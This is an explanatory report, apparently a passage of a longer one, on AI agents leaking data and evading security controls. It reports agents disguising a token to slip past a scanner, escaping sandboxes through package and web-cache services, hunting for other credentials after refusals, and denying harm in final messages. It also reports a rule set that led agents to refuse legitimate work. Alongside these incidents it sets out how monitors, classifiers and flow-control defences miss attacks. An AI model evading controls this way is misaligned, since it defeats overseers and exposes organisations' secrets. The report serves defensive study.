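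Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) recorded causes in more detail in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They used AI agents to find reports and check them against the most detailed sources available, and two models from different companies to label each incident. Their final set contained 199 incidents in which an action chosen by an agent had caused the harm or served an attacker. Of these, 72 caused harm in real use. Of those, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injection.

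Wang and colleagues didn't record intent either, so the last column here is an inference from their labels.

| Cause | Incidents | Likely kind |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy | 23 | Error |
| Unchecked authority, such as a drastic action with no confirmation step | 21 | Mostly error |
| Goal overreach, where the agent left its scope | 10 | Error or evasion |
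| Disregard of an explicit instruction | 7 | Error or evasion |
| Other causes, including the two prompt injections | 11 | Mixed |

On this reading, about 44 of the 72 incidents (61%) were errors, and at least 17 (24%) could be either error or evasion. Breaking a rule isn't enough to show that an agent was deliberately evasive. One assistant deleted more than 200 emails after losing the user's instruction to only suggest deletions, which looks more like forgetting than deliberate disobedience.

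The labels are also uncertain. A third model labelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels and chose the same cause for 55. Only 10 of the 72 involved data disclosure, with no breakdown of their causes, so the 61% figure applies to agent accidents in general and may not hold for leaks.

Wang and colleagues also rebuilt 96 incidents as offline simulations, which provide some evidence about what the agents understood. They examined 164 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm. The agent never mentioned the hazard before acting, although in 64 of those sessions it had already read something that revealed it. Adding a note that explained the hazard and its consequence cut harm by Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 1 of 40 sessions. The note would probably have made less difference if the model had been determined to take the harmful action.

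The same note had less effect on other models, whose harm rates stayed as high as 62%. The researchers replayed the harmful step in 208 sessions and classed 42 as cases where the agent saw the hazard and acted anyway. Even those cases may not be evasion, because an agent can ignore a hazard without bypassing a security control. The simulations also miss some of the most relevant behaviour. No model reproduced 12 of the incidents, including three in which agents left a test environment.

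### Why the catalogues disagree

A different catalogue has a much lower share of incidents without an attacker. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source and had people label 487 records. In 81 of them, a generative AI agent acted and somebody suffered real harm. Of those 81, 34 (42%) had no attacker, compared with 86% of the 72 incidents that Wang and colleagues found.

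Much of the gap probably comes from which incidents each catalogue includes. Wang and colleagues exclude incidents caused by an agent's malicious owner, while Kumar and colleagues include misuse. So when a criminal directs an agent to steal data, the incident raises the share of attacks in Kumar's catalogue but doesn't count in Wang's.

Kumar and colleagues warn that their records can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't give the outcome of any control, so readers can't tell whether a tool blocked the agent, missed it or wasn't there. This makes it very hard to separate error from evasion.

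### Counting deliberate acts

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own tests and 24 from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models. Two companies supplied the other two anonymously. An AI grader scored each case for overreach and deception, and 25 involved both.

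METR's collection can't show what share of leaks are deliberate, because it includes only deliberate acts. It is also incomplete, since METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating but included only those it found most interesting. Not every case involves evading a security tool, because METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) defines overreach broadly enough to include using resources the agent wasn't meant to have.

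METR says that none of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is encouraging, but it is partly due to how METR found the cases, since an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to be on the list.

News reports can also be hard to classify. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding agent that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It collected the computer's variables (settings that can include passwords) and exposed live passwords. The file was missing rather than blocked, so this was probably an error, although an evasive agent might respond to a block in much the same way.

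The agent in that case confessed, according to the headline, but companies shouldn't count on agents confessing. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

### How agents compare with human insiders

Companies often divide leaks by their own staff into negligence, malice and stolen credentials, and surveys have generally found more negligence than malice. Agents' errors fit under negligence and hijacked agents roughly fit under stolen credentials, but evasive agents often aren't malicious.

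A closer human equivalent is an employee who sends work files to a personal account because the office system has blocked them. The employee deliberately bypasses the control but means no harm, and a company might well record the case as negligence. A low rate of malice among staff therefore doesn't show that deliberate evasion is rare, even among people.

The direct comparisons between people and agents cover only exposed credentials in code. In those comparisons, products differed more from one another than agents as a group differed from people. One employee's bad habit mostly affects one employer, but thousands of companies may use the same model, so a change in its behaviour could affect all of them in the same week.

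### What the counts leave out

Many of these figures come from companies that benefit if leaks look common. GitGuardian and Apiiro sell tools for finding problems in code, Cyera sells data security, and Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. It is less clear that these companies would gain from exaggerating the share of leaks that are mistakes, and GitGuardian cautions against blaming Claude Code for the higher leak rate.

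Public code also isn't representative of private code. In GitGuardian's data, 32.2% of internal repositories contained at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones, and 28% of the incidents it recorded happened entirely outside code, in tools such as workplace chat. Counts of public code also miss secrets that agents send to AI providers. An agent might read a password file and include its contents in a prompt, and they can then stay in the provider's logs. Sonar, which sells a scanner for this purpose, points out that this can happen without anything malicious taking place.

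A survey suggests data exposure is more common than the public catalogues imply. Among organisations that had incidents with AI agents, 61% reported data exposure, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. The survey covered 418 professionals, and a security vendor paid for it. The 61% is a share of organisations, so it can't be compared directly with a share of incidents. But Halamish and Tokarev also think most exposures never become public, because companies don't notice them or prefer not to disclose them.

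Deliberate evasion is probably undercounted more than mistakes are. A careless leak often leaves a recognisable key where any scanner can find it, while successful evasion may leave only an unread transcript. METR wants AI companies to log such behaviour systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Why rare evasion can still matter

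Suppose a company's agents would cause 10,000 leaks without security tools, 9,900 of them accidents and 100 involving evasion. The tools miss 30% of the accidents and 90% of the evasive leaks, which leaves 2,970 accidents and 90 evasive leaks. The tools have prevented most of the leaks, but the evasive share has risen from 1% to about 3%. If an evasive leak does more than 33 times as much damage as an accident on average, evasion causes most of the remaining harm.

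Nobody has measured that ratio. Evasive leaks may well be worse, because an evasive agent needs a key that works, whereas many accidental leaks expose keys that don't. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in the configuration files that connect agents to other software, but could confirm only 2,117 as working. The attack on Hugging Face also shows how much damage a single episode can do when hundreds of agents take part.

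Accidental leaks can also be very harmful. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested keys that were valid when they leaked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked. An evasive agent may do little damage if it evades controls only to finish a report and sends the data nowhere dangerous.

Scanners and DLP are worth keeping regardless of the ratio, since preventing 6,930 accidents would matter a lot to most companies. But the tools' alerts would be a poor guide to the remaining risk, because almost all of them would be about mistakes. In this example, only 10 of the 6,940 leaks the tools stopped involved evasion.

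## Controls that do not depend on recognising content

Secret scanners and DLP stop many accidents, but an agent that disguises a key or a customer record may get it past them. Other controls work equally well on disguised data because they don't depend on its content. They limit which credentials an agent holds, what each credential can do, which machines the agent can contact, and where data from a given source may go. Companies have long used versions of the first three with people and ordinary software. Limiting where data may go is newer for agents, but it has by far the most published test results.

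### Credentials the agent never sees

Agents usually find their keys in a settings file or in the memory of the machine they run on. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) point out in *CapSeal* that an agent with this access can reveal a key as easily as use it. They propose a broker, a separate service that holds the keys and carries out approved requests for the agent.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a simple broker for a healthcare setting, which runs beside the agent in a separate, sealed-off environment. When the agent needs an outside service, it sends the broker a request with no key. The broker checks the destination, the size of the request and the number of requests the agent has made, then adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. The agent therefore has no key that it could disguise and send out. An earlier audit had found keys scattered across the agents' files, some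 of them readable by every user of the machine.

The agent can still ask the broker to use the key. If the broker accepts any request to a code-hosting site, an evasive agent could publish a private file there without seeing the key. The broker therefore has to check the action as well as the destination.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) does this by creating a new credential for each approved action. For example, a credential might allow one type of change to one named group of network rules. It lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a common system for running software, and 15 minutes on Amazon's cloud, the shortest time Amazon supports. An agent can do a lot in 15 minutes, so the credential's narrow scope probably matters more than its short lifetime.

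*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping each key in hardware, using a separate key for each service, and letting a person approve individual actions from another device.

All of these are proposals with little measurement behind them. Jin and colleagues built a prototype and planned how to test it. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two papers on how agents should get credentials and prove whom they act for. Another survey, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), finds that agent software still handles secrets in ad hoc ways, and that access is harder to keep narrow when several agents share a job.

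The argument for brokers is therefore that an agent can't leak a key it doesn't have. That argument is strong, but it applies only to keys, and a single flaw in the broker could expose all of them.

### Permission at the resource

The system that receives a request can also decide whether to allow it. OpenAI's long-running model disguised an authentication token to get it past a scanner, apparently to obtain other systems' solutions. If the evaluation system had denied the model access to those solutions regardless of its token, the disguise would not have helped it get them.

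Ordinary keys make this difficult. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that anyone who has a key can use it, and the service can't distinguish the intended agent from an intruder. Other credentials identify the user or the program, but neither is enough to show that the user wanted a particular action. An agent can act for a genuine user and still go well beyond what that user requested. Access decisions need to be based on which agent is making the request, for whom, and for what task.

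The system also needs to check an agent's permissions each time the agent uses them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five partner agencies, describes a hypothetical customer-support agent whose permissions are checked only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, and the agent goes on using the old approval to reach sensitive account functions.

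Published tests of this design are hard to find. In Dhuri's experiment, when the gate was off, the services themselves rejected some of the agents' forbidden requests, but the services were invented and the numbers were tiny.

Permission checks take considerable administrative work, since somebody has to decide what each agent may do at each service and update the rules when the job changes. Like a reference monitor, they don't help when an agent misuses access it needs.

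### Indirect paths as a design problem

Disguising content also doesn't help an agent get past an egress filter that blocks every destination not on an allowlist. The filter's weakness is the services it permits. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that an allowlist gives an agent "the reach of any destination it can take over".

In the worst case, an agent can reach every machine on its allowlist, every machine those machines can contact, and so on. If an allowlist has only three entries but one of them can contact the whole internet, the agent can potentially reach the whole internet, even if the other two can contact nothing else.

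GitLab, which sells software-development tools, recommends four changes to package services:

- Block the administrative functions, which a program that only downloads packages never needs.
- Let the service contact only the public registries that it copies packages from.
- Monitor its traffic, which is normally so monotonous that large outward transfers should stand out.
- Protect any internal service that an untrusted agent can reach as if it faced the public internet.

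GitLab doesn't report tests of these measures. Limiting the service's own connections looks the most valuable, because it limits how far an attack can go even if the agent finds an unknown flaw. A company could go further and copy approved packages into a store with no internet connection. Developers would then have to wait for someone to add each new package, which might also delay urgent security updates.

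### Changes at OpenAI and AISI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI temporarily blocked all outbound traffic from the affected type of research workload and removed the package service that the agents had used to get out. It also required each workload to run in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

OpenAI's longer-term design has two separate layers of network isolation, one around each sandbox and another in the surrounding group of machines. High-risk code must run in virtual machines, and the company is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that such code can still reach. Other controls are meant to stop an agent, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network limits.

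The July events suggest the separate layers are worthwhile. The agent that got out through the package service on July 9 had already gained full control of the virtual machine hosting its sandbox, but the network controls still blocked its direct request.

The plan may still leave an indirect path to the internet open. It bars high-risk workloads from direct and indirect internet access, but lets some use a service that supplies cached web content. On May 26, agents in an unrelated research workload used OpenAI's existing web cache, which was intended to give them controlled access to web content, to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI cut back connections to the cache in July, but whether the new arrangement prevents this will depend on how strictly the service limits what agents can send.

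OpenAI has published no test results for the network layers, the virtual machines or the changes to shared services. It says that initial assessments are under way and that it is developing tools to test its controls regularly. Results would be useful, because agents got past its earlier repair of the package service within days.

AISI has changed the default for its hacking tests by requiring a justification for internet access. Its other tests already had fine-grained network controls. AISI had judged the risk of internet access in the hacking tests acceptable with earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It has reported no results for the new rule or for the finer controls it is building. A useful measure of the new rule would be how often staff decide a test doesn't need the internet.

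### Tracking where data came from

Access rules can't easily stop an agent from reading a file it needs and then sending the contents to the wrong person. Information-flow control tries to do so by labelling data with the people allowed to read it. If an agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result keeps only the readers they have in common:

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

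Suppose finance and sales may read one file, and finance and legal may read another. Only finance may read a summary of both. Before the agent can send the summary, the software checks that every recipient is on the summary's list of readers. The agent could translate, shorten or encode the text without changing the result of the check, because the list depends on which files went into the summary, not on how the text looks.

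Another label marks data as untrusted, much as static analysis marks tainted values, and the software can block important actions that this data has influenced. This mainly defends against prompt injection.

Language models make labelling difficult because anything a model reads may influence everything it writes afterwards. One confidential document could therefore restrict all of an agent's later work. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, deal with this by hiding most data from the model that makes the decisions.

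CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, builds on an idea by the programmer Simon Willison. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads emails and documents but can't use tools. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a separate interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to send Bob a reminder and says that Bob's address is in an email. A malicious email might cause the second model to supply someone else's address. But the interpreter records that the address came from an email, so it can ask the user to confirm before sending anything.

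FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the main model choose one action at a time. When a tool returns data that would restrict the agent's later actions, FIDES shows the main model a placeholder, which it can pass to another tool without seeing the data. If the main model needs a fact from the data, it can ask an isolated model and require a yes-or-no answer, which can carry only one bit of information.

### Test results for CaMeL and FIDES

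Most tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks and a set of planted instructions meant to misdirect the agent. Costa, Köpf and colleagues tested FIDES on it with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). After they removed cases the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on.

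The rules also stopped a lot of legitimate work. These are the shares of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four types, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent without rules. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Both models are old now, and the rules may lower newer models' scores less.

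The perfect security score comes partly from how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from, so it would have to either distrust more data and lose more useful work, or accept some gaps.

In its original evaluation, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks with comparable task performance, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Later tests in *SecureClaw* (2026), *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) confirm the security but find a much larger loss of usefulness. Each paper compared CaMeL with its own rival system, and *The LLMbda Calculus* used only the banking tasks.

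| Test of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 30% | 61% with the rival system |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* | 0 of 588 finished checks | 38% | 67% to 71% with CaMeL's rules off |
| Xu and colleagues | 20 of 13,935 | 25% | 59% for an undefended agent |

Xu and colleagues used 15 openly available models, most of them small. Some couldn't reliably write the programs that CaMeL needs, and one failed to produce a working program in 68% of runs. A better model should write them more reliably. But *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that GPT-5.2 scored the same 38% as another model, because the rules forbade many of the tasks.

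The low attack rates also don't show how much the labels contribute. About two-thirds of the banking attacks required an action that a program written for the user's task would never include. CaMeL writes the program before it reads any untrusted data, so those attacks would generally fail even without the labels.

Flow control can be expensive to run. In the test by Xu and colleagues, CaMeL processed about 94,000 word fragments per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), running the models on 17 computer-use tasks, with up to five attempts at each, cost $5.40 in total with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES. Costa and colleagues say they had not optimised FIDES for efficiency.

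How well FIDES works also depends on its rules, because it can't block a flow that they allow. *APPA* (2026), which presents another rival system, reports that 5% to 31% of attacks succeeded against FIDES in one set-up, and stresses that the figures apply only to the configurations it tested.

### Would flow control stop an evasive agent?

These tests all involve hijacked agents. An evasive agent may be following an honest request and may have read nothing untrusted, so labels that record whether data is trusted wouldn't stop it. The lists of permitted readers still would, because they apply regardless of why the agent sends the data.

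A company would have to enforce both kinds of rule to get this benefit. Costa and colleagues describe an option that enforces only the trust rule and treats any disclosure by a trusted agent as intentional. That is reasonable when the only concern is instructions from outsiders, but it lets an evasive agent send confidential data anywhere.

Retrying should also help an agent less than it would against a filter that misses 5% of attempts. If the labels are right and the software applies them correctly, a forbidden flow fails on the twentieth attempt as it did on the first. A persistent agent may still come across data with a missing or incorrect label.

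Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, ran the most demanding test, on their system for controlling agents that use web browsers. An adversary chose the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted content, so the result didn't depend on the model resisting the attack. No attack succeeded with any of five leading models, and the agents completed 67% to 86% of ordinary tasks. This is closer to a test of deliberate evasion, although an evasive agent might act before reading anything untrusted.

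The trial used 28 invented websites with correct labels on every part of every page. On the real internet, each trusted site's operator would have to add the labels. SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted and public, so if an operator forgot to label a page of customer records, the agent could send those records anywhere.

Labelling is also harder when a tool can do many things. Zverev and colleagues note that earlier systems assumed each tool had a specific effect, such as sending an email, whereas a click in a browser might follow a link or delete an account. The command shell that coding agents use is probably even harder to label, because a single command can read, combine and send many files.

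Labels can also get lost when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that data one CaMeL agent treated as untrusted could reach another as a trusted instruction. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL protection and 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own. A revised version that kept the labels attached between agents reduced the rate to 0.0%, but the agents completed fewer tasks.

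The software that enforces the rules can also have faults. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports places where CaMeL's interpreter didn't carry labels forward correctly. The paper's replacement comes with a machine-checked proof that rules out such faults in the interpreter, but the proof doesn't show whether a company chose the right labels.

FIDES controls only direct flows of data, even when the labels are correct. Someone who can see which actions an agent takes may be able to infer a little about the data behind them. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference, which would also prevent such inferences, too restrictive for a useful agent.

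### Installing a package and posting a result

Suppose an agent has to install a charting package, analyse a file of sales figures and post a short comment on a project page. Only the sales and finance teams may read the file, and everyone who can see the page belongs to one of those teams.

The agent has the sales file, its instructions and its own identity, but no passwords. It can reach a store of approved packages, which has no internet connection, and a broker that accepts only comments for this page. The broker attaches a credential that lasts 15 minutes and is valid only for that purpose. Two independent network layers block all other traffic, and the posting tool checks labels.

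| What fails | What the agent could then do | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The broker reveals its credential | Hold a working key | The key allows only comments on one page, for 15 minutes |
| The project site stops checking permissions | Nothing extra through the broker | The broker accepts only comments for this page |
| The agent takes over the package store | Use the store's connections | The store can't reach the internet |
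| One network layer | Nothing extra | The other layer, unless it has the same flaw |
| Both network layers | Send the sales file anywhere | The passwords remain in the broker |
| The label check | Post anything from any file it holds | Only the two teams can see the page |

Losing both network layers is the worst case because the broker and the site's permissions protect credentials, not data the agent already has. The company could reduce the damage by giving the agent only the columns it needs. The network limits also matter if the package is malicious, since its code would run with the agent's access.

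Even if nothing fails, the agent can still write anything in the comment. Xu and colleagues' proposed system, *CapLite*, has the same limit. It allows an action only if details such as the recipient or the amount appear in the user's request, and none of the 13,935 attacks in their main test succeeded. But it does not restrict the text of a message, so confidential data could still go to a recipient the user had named.

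Labels would help if the project page were open to customers. The software would then block any comment based on the sales file, even one that said only that sales had risen. To allow some comments, the company could let the agent publish a single word such as "up" or "down", though this would make the comments less useful. It could also have a person approve each comment, but it would then depend on the reviewer noticing a disguised figure.

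### Official guidance

The guidance from Australia's cyber security centre and its partners is fairly specific about credentials and network access. CISA (2026), the US agency that helped write it, announced it on May 1. Among other things, it recommends that organisations:

- replace permanent keys with credentials that expire when the job ends
- check identity and permission centrally for every request
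- prevent agents from changing their own privileges or writing to the logs
- require human review or approval where an error would be costly, with outbound network traffic as one example
- let the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when a person must approve an action.

These are recommendations rather than legal requirements, and the agencies don't report tests of how much each one helps. The recommendations also leave room for interpretation. Asking a person to approve every outbound connection would be impractical for an agent that downloads dozens of packages, but approving each new destination might be manageable. Willison reports that CaMeL's developers warn that people who get too many requests may start approving them automatically.

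In their guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend content inspection, using DLP tuned to the behaviour of agents, as one of several overlapping controls. They advise organisations to test regularly whether their agents can get past filters, monitors and human approval, but acknowledge that current tests of agent security can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions.

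## Watching whole sessions and acting on a block

A filter checks one action at a time. If it blocks a file, it usually treats the agent's next attempt as a new case, even if that attempt comes seconds later with the same data. A session monitor checks the agent's whole sequence of actions, so it can connect a block with what the agent does next. It can also pause the work and alert a person. The monitor is usually another language model that reads the agent's actions, written reasoning, or both.

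Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from the company's own work. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A filter that checked only the destination might have allowed this, because programmers post to such sites every day. An automatic check that took account of the user's request blocked the action and asked the user what to do.

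### OpenAI's replays

OpenAI built a session monitor after its long-running model disguised a token to get past a scanner. The monitor looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm.

To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran them with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low in severity. OpenAI gives no numbers. A replay also doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, because models act partly at random and the recreated settings weren't exact.

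Some of the misses might worry other companies more. In one, the agent tried without a good reason to log in to other OpenAI employees' machines, and failed. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Luck was part of the reason neither attempt did much damage.

OpenAI's Codex has a check called auto-review. When an agent requests an action that needs extra permission, another model reviews the request first and can block it or ask the user. OpenAI ran auto-review on sessions from the Hugging Face attack. In these preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. OpenAI doesn't report how many sessions it tested or how many harmless actions the check would have flagged.

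A monitor that flags most dangerous actions may be enough if its first flag stops the session. Suppose it has a 60% chance of flagging each dangerous action, independent of the others. It then has a 94% chance of flagging at least one of the first three, and a longer attack gives it more chances. But it would miss 40% of attacks that need only one forbidden action.

In a test by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic paid for, planted instructions hijacked GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts when it had full access and 5.83% when auto-review was on. Auto-review prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version, and the test didn't cover agents that evade controls on their own initiative.

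### Error rates in Claude Code

Anthropic has published more detailed figures for auto mode, which replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first flags.

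| Stage | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | Missed, of 52 real overreaching actions | Missed, of 1,000 invented leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Many of the invented leaks involved disguised data, so 5.7% is a fairly good result. The 17% miss rate is less certain, because with only 52 cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

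Auto mode did much worse in an outside stress test. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it missed 115 of 142 actions (81%) that went beyond what the user had authorised, and blocked 19.8% of the permitted ones. The figures imply that 51 of the misses never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows some kinds of action, such as editing project files, without review. The classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed.

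These figures come from a secondhand summary, so they need some caution. They could be consistent with Anthropic's, since the stress test used constructed scenarios and Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions. But a company can't assume that its own agents will behave like those in Anthropic's sample.

### Why most alerts would be false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alerts if evasion is rare. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions, of which 10 are evasive, and its monitor catches 90% of evasive sessions and flags 1% of honest ones. The monitor raises 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is correct.

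In general, if a share *p* of sessions are evasive, the monitor's recall is *r* and its false-alarm rate is *f*, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Better recall would barely improve precision here. Catching all 10 evasive sessions would raise it from 0.9% to 1%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%.

A second signal can help much more if it makes different mistakes. The table assumes the company adds another monitor with the same error rates.

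| When the company calls a person | Evasive sessions flagged | Honest sessions flagged | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first monitor raises an alarm | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Both do, and their errors are independent | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Both do, but the second repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms | 8.1 | 200 | 4% |
| Either does, and their errors are independent | 9.9 | 1,990 | 0.5% |

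If each alert takes ten minutes to check, one monitor creates about 168 hours of work. Requiring two independent monitors to agree cuts that to about three hours but misses roughly one more session. If the monitors share a fifth of their false alarms, most of the gain in precision disappears.

The two passes of Anthropic's classifier aren't independent in this sense, because they read the same material. A network alert and a monitor that reads transcripts are more likely to make different mistakes. AISI used a transcript monitor to look for cheating in its tests and warned that it may have missed some cases. In one test, an agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and this set off a separate security alert.

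Companies also can't call a person for every block. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, include at least one refusal. At that rate, 100,000 sessions would include about 10,000 with a refusal, and probably very few of those would involve evasion. The agent's actions after a refusal should be more informative than the refusal itself.

### Decoy credentials

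A decoy credential is a fake password or key that a company leaves where an intruder might look. Any attempt to use it raises an alarm. No real task requires the decoy, so honest users have little reason to touch it, and it could be a good second signal.

Searching agents' output for planted secrets detected only 30% of attacks in Chauhan and Revankar's test. Monitoring attempts to log in with a decoy key might catch evasive agents more often, because an agent looking for access often has to try a key to find out whether it works. If an agent found one working key and four decoys and tried them in random order, it would have an 80% chance of trying a decoy first. The chance would be lower if the agent could recognise the decoys.

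Agents sometimes search for keys after a refusal. Anthropic describes one that got an authentication error and, without asking, began searching settings for other access tokens. In Dhuri's experiment, an agent tried an administrator's token from a backup file. A decoy token in either place might have raised an alarm immediately.

That evidence is indirect, and direct tests of decoys on evasive agents are hard to find. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems but hasn't published results.

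### What happens after a refusal

Auto mode stops an agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session and hands control to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. The classifier's 5.7% miss rate on invented leaks is close to the 5% in the earlier calculation about retries, so the limit on refusals matters as much as the classifier's accuracy.

Stopping a session at the first refusal would interrupt too much honest work. If each action has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, an honest session with 200 actions has a 55% chance of at least one. Auto mode therefore returns a reason for each refusal, along with an instruction to find a safer method and not try to get around the block. The explanation helps honest agents, but an adaptive agent can also learn from it.

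Instructions can improve how agents handle setbacks. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) turned 461 records of coding agents' failures into 15 rules. One rule is to diagnose a failed command and then make a single limited correction. They tested the rules on 100 new tasks, each containing a trap such as an unsafe request or a missing file. They ran each task three times with the rules and three times without them.

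With the rules, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share that fully succeeded rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. But the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of those runs. The scorers could also tell which runs had used the rules.

AgentGuard adds rules to the agent's instructions but doesn't monitor or block anything. Its test covered ordinary failures, not evasion. A company could use such rules so that fewer sessions go wrong, but it would still need a monitor for the rest.

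### Who stops the agent

A stopping rule specifies in advance when staff must halt the work. OpenAI had no effective stopping rule in June, when its staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor of its models' reasoning and actions finds something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

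These limits could have helped on July 19. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43 UTC. A total limit of one hour would have paused the tests by about 13:03.

OpenAI also estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what had happened. A page alone also would not have been enough, given the response in June.

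Someone also has to be responsible for connecting the signals. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents exchanging messages in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know the message board existed. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must join a response and who can pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. It has not yet reported how well these arrangements work.

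AISI applied a stopping rule to itself after its summer incident. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk hacking tests and committed to tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests before resuming them. It resumed most testing around the start of October. Few businesses would accept such a long interruption after every serious alert, so they also need smaller steps, such as pausing one agent or revoking one credential.

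The user who started the session may be a poor choice to receive alerts. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic wants people to use auto mode, and testers on an unfamiliar project may be less careful than people protecting their own work. But the decline over time is a good reason to send serious alerts to someone who hasn't spent the day approving routine requests.

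### Can monitors trust written reasoning?

Written reasoning can reveal what an agent intends before it acts. OpenAI's long-running model wrote openly about getting around the scanner. But a monitor that depends on such admissions stops working if models become less candid.

Developers can cause this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

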